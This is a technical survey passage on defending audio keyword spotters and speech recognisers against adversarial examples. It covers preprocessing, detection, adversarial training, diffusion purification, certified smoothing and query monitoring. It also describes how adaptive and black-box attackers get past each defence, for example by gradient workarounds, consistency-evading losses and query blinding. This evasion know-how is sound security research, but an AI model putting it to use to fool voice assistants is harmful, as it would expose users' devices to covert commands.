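The defences that need the least computation change the sound slightly before it reaches the spotter. The aim is to destroy the perturbation but not the word. One such defence, quantising, rounds each sample to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, tested it against the genetic algorithm by Alzantot and colleagues, with changes of at most 5 units per sample on the 16-bit scale. With a rounding step of 256,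 a change of 5 alters the rounded value of only about 2% of samples, those already near the midpoint between two multiples.

Rounding the audio samples cut the attack's success rate from 84% to 2.1% and lowered accuracy on clean clips only from 89.2% to 89.0%. Halving the sampling rate and replacing each sample with the median of its neighbours worked almost as well. But only 63.8% of the altered clips got their original label back, so about a third still got a wrong label that the attacker hadn't chosen. Rounding also works only against quiet perturbations. FAPG's limit of 0.03 is 983 units, or nearly four rounding steps, so much of its perturbation would survive.

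A defender can also use such changes to detect attacks. Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita (2018), in *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples*, ran the Sainath-Parada CNN on each clip before and after processing, and flagged the clip if the label changed. They used 1,800 adversarial clips from the same genetic algorithm and 1,800 clean ones. The last column follows from the precision and recall they report:

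| Processing | Altered clips flagged | Clean clips flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Band-pass filter | 40.6% | 1.1% |
| MP3 compression | 70.7% | 4.8% |
| AAC compression | 81.2% | 4.3% |
| Opus speech codec | 81.8% | 4.8% |
| Stereo panning and 1% lengthening | 82.4% | 3.6% |
| Speex speech codec | 88.5% | 6.0% |
| Any two of the six | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Speex probably does best because it models the human vocal tract and keeps little that doesn't sound like speech. Attacks on real devices are rare, so most of the clips flagged there would be clean. If one clip in a thousand were adversarial, the vote in the bottom row would flag about 70 clean clips for every adversarial one it caught. Some of those false alarms would do little harm, because the CNN labelled only 40.4% of the flagged clean clips correctly.

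Each method requires another pass through the spotter. On the microcontroller from *Hello Edge*, seven passes would take 84 milliseconds instead of 12, not counting the codecs. More recently, researchers have tried neural codecs instead. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026) reports that how well these protect sentence recognisers depends on the attack.

### When the attacker knows the defence

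In the tests above, the attacker made the perturbations without knowing about the defence. In an adaptive test, the attacker includes the defence in the optimisation. If T is the processing step, a targeted attack then looks for:

the δ that minimises −log Pₜ(T(x + δ)), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Rounding seems to prevent this because its exact gradient is zero almost everywhere. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a standard workaround, which is to apply the real T when calculating the output but treat it as leaving the input unchanged when calculating the gradient. If T is random, the attacker averages the gradient over several draws. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen published defences and weakened all of them, although nearly all had already undergone some form of adaptive test. They conclude that such tests cannot be automated,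 because each defence needs its own attack.

Yang and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on transcription. They countered the rounding defence by building the perturbation from whole multiples of 256, which rounding leaves intact. The attack succeeded in 98% to 100% of attempts, but on one dataset the perturbation rose from −36 dB to −11 dB relative to the speech, about an 18-fold increase in amplitude. They call the increase small, though it would probably not seem small to a listener.

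Defences did worse on keywords. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested five simple ones against a PGD attack on a classifier of the spoken digits in Speech Commands: median smoothing, average smoothing, a lower sampling rate, a low-pass filter and a band-pass filter. After 100 steps, with the total change to each audio sample limited to just 0.002, accuracy was 1% with each defence, the same as with none. Median smoothing and the lower sampling rate had both looked nearly perfect against the genetic algorithm.

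### Comparing several recognisers

*A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (Zeng, Su and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector that runs several different transcription systems on the same recording. The detector converts each transcript into a code for its pronunciation, so that "their" and "there" count as the same, and measures how similar the codes are. A small classifier then uses the similarity scores to label the recording as adversarial or not, with an accuracy of 99.88%.

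The method compares the outputs of several systems and relies on perturbations not transferring between them. Zeng and colleagues expected that perturbations would eventually transfer, so they also trained the classifier on made-up scores that imitate an attack on several systems at once. ZQ-Attack has since produced commands that worked on four commercial services, and a detector comparing only those four would have missed them.

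Perturbations that fool one keyword spotter fairly often fool another, but an untargeted perturbation may make the two give different wrong labels, in which case comparing the labels would still reveal the attack. Ordinary errors are a larger problem, because two spotters that are each wrong on 5% of clean clips can disagree on up to 10% of them. A second spotter also doubles the memory and computing time, so makers usually run the second wake-word check only after the small detector fires.

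### Checking consistency over time

Yang and colleagues' own defence transcribes the first half of a recording separately and checks whether the result matches the start of the full transcript. For a clean recording of "then good bye said the rats and they went home", the first half gave "then good bye said the raps". For an adversarial recording transcribed as "hey google", the first half gave "he is".

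The area under the curve (AUC) measures detection. It is the chance that a detector rates a random adversarial recording as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The consistency check reached 0.93 and 0.94 on two collections of sentences.

They didn't try it on Speech Commands, because a single one-second word has little structure over time to check. A keyword spotter also returns one label for the whole clip, so there is no first half of the answer to compare, and no correct label for the "le" of "left". A defender could instead test whether the label stays the same when the clip's timing is altered. A smart speaker already does something like this when it averages over successive windows. A defender could also shuffle pieces of the clip, as Deng and colleagues did. However, cutting clips into three pieces lowered BC-ResNet's accuracy by 7.5 percentage points, so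 this check would flag at least that share of clean clips, and Time Shuffle already optimises its perturbations over these reorderings.

Even for sentences, the check fails against an attacker who knows about it. Tramèr and colleagues added a second term to the attack:

loss(whole recording, target sentence) + loss(first part, start of target sentence)

They applied the second term at a quarter, half and three quarters of the recording at once, so that the attack would also work if the defender chose the cutting point at random. Every attempt produced the target sentence and passed the check. The typical peak change rose from 41 to 46 units on the 16-bit scale, an increase of about 1 dB.

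Yang and colleagues tested a similar combined attack and found that random cutting points still gave an AUC of 0.79 to 0.89 when they measured inconsistency by word errors. Tramèr and colleagues suspected a mistake in that test because the attack had no limit on loudness, so it should always succeed eventually, if only by drowning out the original speech.

DeepSpeech carries information from one moment to the next in a hidden state. In *Adversarial Audio Attacks that Evade Temporal Dependency*, Liu and Ditzler (2020) trained the perturbation so that the output depended less on this state and more on the sound at each moment. This makes the transcript of part of a recording resemble that of the whole. The AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.66, but the perturbation was 15 dB louder than in the ordinary attack. Tramèr and colleagues' simpler method was quieter and more successful.

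### Looking for traces in the spectrum

Speech has little energy at high frequencies, so added noise stands out more there, but MFCCs describe that region coarsely. Nielsen and Tan (2022) therefore reversed the filter bank in *Leveraging Domain Features for Detecting Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Speech Recognition*, with narrow bands at high frequencies and wide ones at low frequencies, and trained a small CNN to separate clean from adversarial audio. Their data included the genetic algorithm attack on a keyword spotter and Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech.

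| Trained on | Tested on | AUC, MFCCs | AUC, reversed filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword attack | Keyword attack | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Transcription attack | Keyword attack | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Keyword attack | Transcription attack | 0.53 | 0.67 |

The detector recognises the attack it was trained on almost perfectly, but may do little better than guessing on a different one. The keyword attack is probably easier to detect because its noise is more audible. Nielsen and Tan also found that background noise can greatly reduce detection, which matters for a smart speaker in a noisy kitchen.

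An attacker could avoid leaving traces at high frequencies. Yakura and Sakuma already limit their perturbations to 1–4 kHz so that they survive playback. The detector is also large for a small device. It has about 140,000 parameters, which take up 140 KB at one byte each, twice the size of the spotter on the *Hello Edge* microcontroller.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the spotter itself. At each training step, the defender attacks the current model and trains it to label the altered clips correctly:

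find the model parameters that minimise the average of (the largest loss for any δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε)

PGD approximately solves the inner problem. With ten PGD steps, each altered clip needs ten extra gradients, so training is many times slower. The finished spotter is no larger or slower than before, so this is the most practical of these defences for a microcontroller. *VIC-KD* (2023) uses distillation for the same purpose in keyword spotters, training a small network to imitate another.

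Wu and colleagues compared adversarial training with their own defence, AudioPure, on the spoken digits. The table gives accuracy. The PGD attack in one column can change each sample by at most 0.002, and in the other the total length of the change, ‖δ‖₂, is at most 0.253. FAKEBOB is a black-box attack that estimates gradients from scores.

| Defence | Clean | PGD, per sample | PGD, total | FAKEBOB |
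|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1% | 0% | 21% |
| Median smoothing | 100% | 1% | 0% | 21% |
| Low-pass filter | 100% | 1% | 0% | 20% |
| Adversarial training | 100% | 71% | 65% | 92% |
| AudioPure | 97% | 84% | 84% | 86% |

Adversarial training worked best against the black-box attack and didn't reduce accuracy on clean clips. It was less effective when the attacker had the model's parameters, and less effective still under a type of perturbation limit that wasn't used in training. The perturbation limit of 0.002 is a fifteenth of FAPG's, so the results don't show that a keyword spotter trained this way would resist FAPG.

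### Cleaning the input with a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic sound by removing a little noise at a time. AudioPure uses one to clean each clip before classification:

1. Scale the clip down slightly and add random noise, enough to drown out the perturbation.
2. Run the last few denoising steps of the diffusion model, three by default, to recover clean speech.
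3. Pass the result to the unchanged spotter.

In the two PGD columns, the attacker knew about AudioPure and calculated exact gradients through all its steps. Averaging these gradients over more random draws barely helped the attacker, so the randomness alone doesn't explain AudioPure's resistance.

The number of cleaning steps AudioPure uses has to match the loudness of the attack. Against attacks limited to 0.002, accuracy was 94% with one step and 67% with ten, because heavy cleaning also removes parts of the word. Against attacks limited to 0.016, one step gave 0% and five gave 69%. At FAPG's limit of 0.03, accuracy was 42% with five steps, and at 0.05 it was 0%. These figures come from a PGD attack with ten iterations, and more iterations would probably lower them. On a separate set of four keywords, accuracy under a similar attack was 61% with AudioPure and 0% without it.

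AudioPure takes 1.02 seconds to clean a one-second clip on an RTX 3090, a powerful graphics card, so it couldn't keep up with a continuous stream. A microcontroller couldn't run the model at all. AudioPure would fit better on a server that checks wake words after the device detects them, but the server can't recover a wake word that the device missed and never sent. Research on recovering the right label continues, for example in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026).

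### What a guarantee covers

All the accuracies above could fall if someone found a better attack. Randomised smoothing instead gives a mathematical guarantee. The defender adds random noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the clip, classifies each one, and takes the most common label. If a share p of noisy copies gets that label, no perturbation with a total length below R can change the result:

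R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.84, R is about 0.5. In practice, the defender estimates a cautious lower limit for p.

Wu and colleagues combined this method with the diffusion model at σ = 0.5, using 100,000 noisy copies per clip. They guaranteed a correct label for 40% of clips against perturbations of length up to R = 0.25, for 21% at R = 1 and for 13% at R = 1.5. A perturbation that changes all 16,000 samples by 0.002 has a length of 0.253, so the guarantee at R = 0.25 covers roughly the attacks in the table above. It holds for 40% of clips, whereas 84% were still classified correctly under PGD. FAPG's limit allows a length of 3.8, far outside the guarantee, and the artificial echo in *AdvReverb* changes the waveform even more.

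The *Hello Edge* microcontroller would need 20 minutes to classify 100,000 copies, not counting any denoising. A device could vote over fewer copies, but the guarantee would be weaker.

### Defences against estimated gradients

An attacker who trains a generator on queries treats the defence and the spotter as one black box, so the estimated gradients include the defence's effect. In Wu and colleagues' test, for example, accuracy under the FAKEBOB attack was between 16% and 24% with the five simple defences in place, about the same as the 21% without any defence.

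Rounding limits the choice of trial steps. If the defence rounds samples to multiples of 256 units, a trial change of one unit moves only about 60 of 16,000 samples to a different multiple, so the measured slope is very noisy. Changes of about 256 units, or 0.008, work better and are still well within FAPG's limit.

Random noise is a more direct obstacle. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) proposes adding fresh noise to every input, which disturbs the small differences between answers from which the attacker estimates the gradient. Let s be the typical trial change per sample and ν the size of the defender's noise. For a smooth loss, the number of directions needed for the same accuracy grows by a factor of about:

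1 + 2 · (ν/s)²

If the noise equals the trial change, the attacker needs three times as many directions, and if it is ten times as large, 201 times as many. The attacker can respond with larger trial changes. Against noise of 0.002, changes of 0.01 need 8% more directions, although the loss may curve over such a distance and bias the estimate. The defender can't simply add more noise, because this also lowers accuracy on clean clips.

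*On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) argues that even slight input noise keeps an attacker's gradient estimates from converging to the true gradient. But the attacker can average many noisy outputs to estimate the gradient of the average loss under noise. This is the gradient the attacker needs, because the finished perturbation must also work under noise. Training a generator already averages these estimates over thousands of steps.

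In *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization*, Khan, Khan and colleagues (2019) randomise the model's outputs instead of the input, and report that this stopped two adaptive black-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues warn that score-based and decision-only attacks do poorly against random defences, so a failed attack of either kind is weak evidence of security. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) continues this line of defence.

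If a detector only accepts or rejects clips, a rejected clip returns no probabilities, so the attacker doesn't know whether it was nearly accepted or which change would help. If the detector rejects most clips early in training, the generator has almost nothing to learn from. The attacker could start with perturbations too quiet to trigger the detector and raise the limit gradually, or use the number of clips that pass in each batch as feedback. If the detector uses public tools such as Speex, the attacker can run a copy of that part and practise on it without querying the target system.

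### Limiting scores and queries

A service can defend itself by returning only the winning label. Each measurement then takes a dozen or more queries instead of one, which would raise the estimated 11 million training queries to more than 100 million. This defence offers no protection against an attacker who trains a substitute model on labels, as Fan and colleagues did.

A service can also watch for attacks in progress. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposes keeping a history of queries and looking for sequences that suggest someone is building an adversarial example. It also describes query blinding, a countermeasure in which the attacker transforms the queries to get past the monitor.

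Later work on image classifiers has produced both stronger attacks and new defences. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) introduced OARS, which adjusts the trial steps and redraws queries to avoid detection. With OARS, the best attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time against all four monitoring systems tested, including the strongest, where success had been close to 0%. *AdvQDet* (2024) reports stopping six attacks that use OARS within three queries on average. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) finds that OARS still gets past its monitor, but only by adding so much noise that it defeats the purpose of the attack.

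Training a generator would produce a different pattern of queries from a search on one clip. If the attacker tries one random direction per clip, only two nearly identical queries arrive together, and the next hundred are recordings of other words. But an attacker with about 30,000 recordings who follows FAPG's schedule would use each one about 30 times, so a monitor that keeps a long query history could still detect the repetition.

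Monitoring requires a server that sees the queries. If the spotter runs on a device the attacker owns, the attacker can reset the device, buy another or run the extracted software on a computer. A microcontroller with a few hundred kilobytes of memory also cannot store a history of millions of queries. Its best protection is that the attacker learns only whether it woke up, and that each trial takes as long as the sound lasts.

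A cap of 10,000 queries would stop an attacker from training a generator but might leave enough labels to train a substitute. Time Shuffle sent no queries to its targets and still made two spotters mislabel more than half of the clips, so capping or monitoring queries would not have stopped it.
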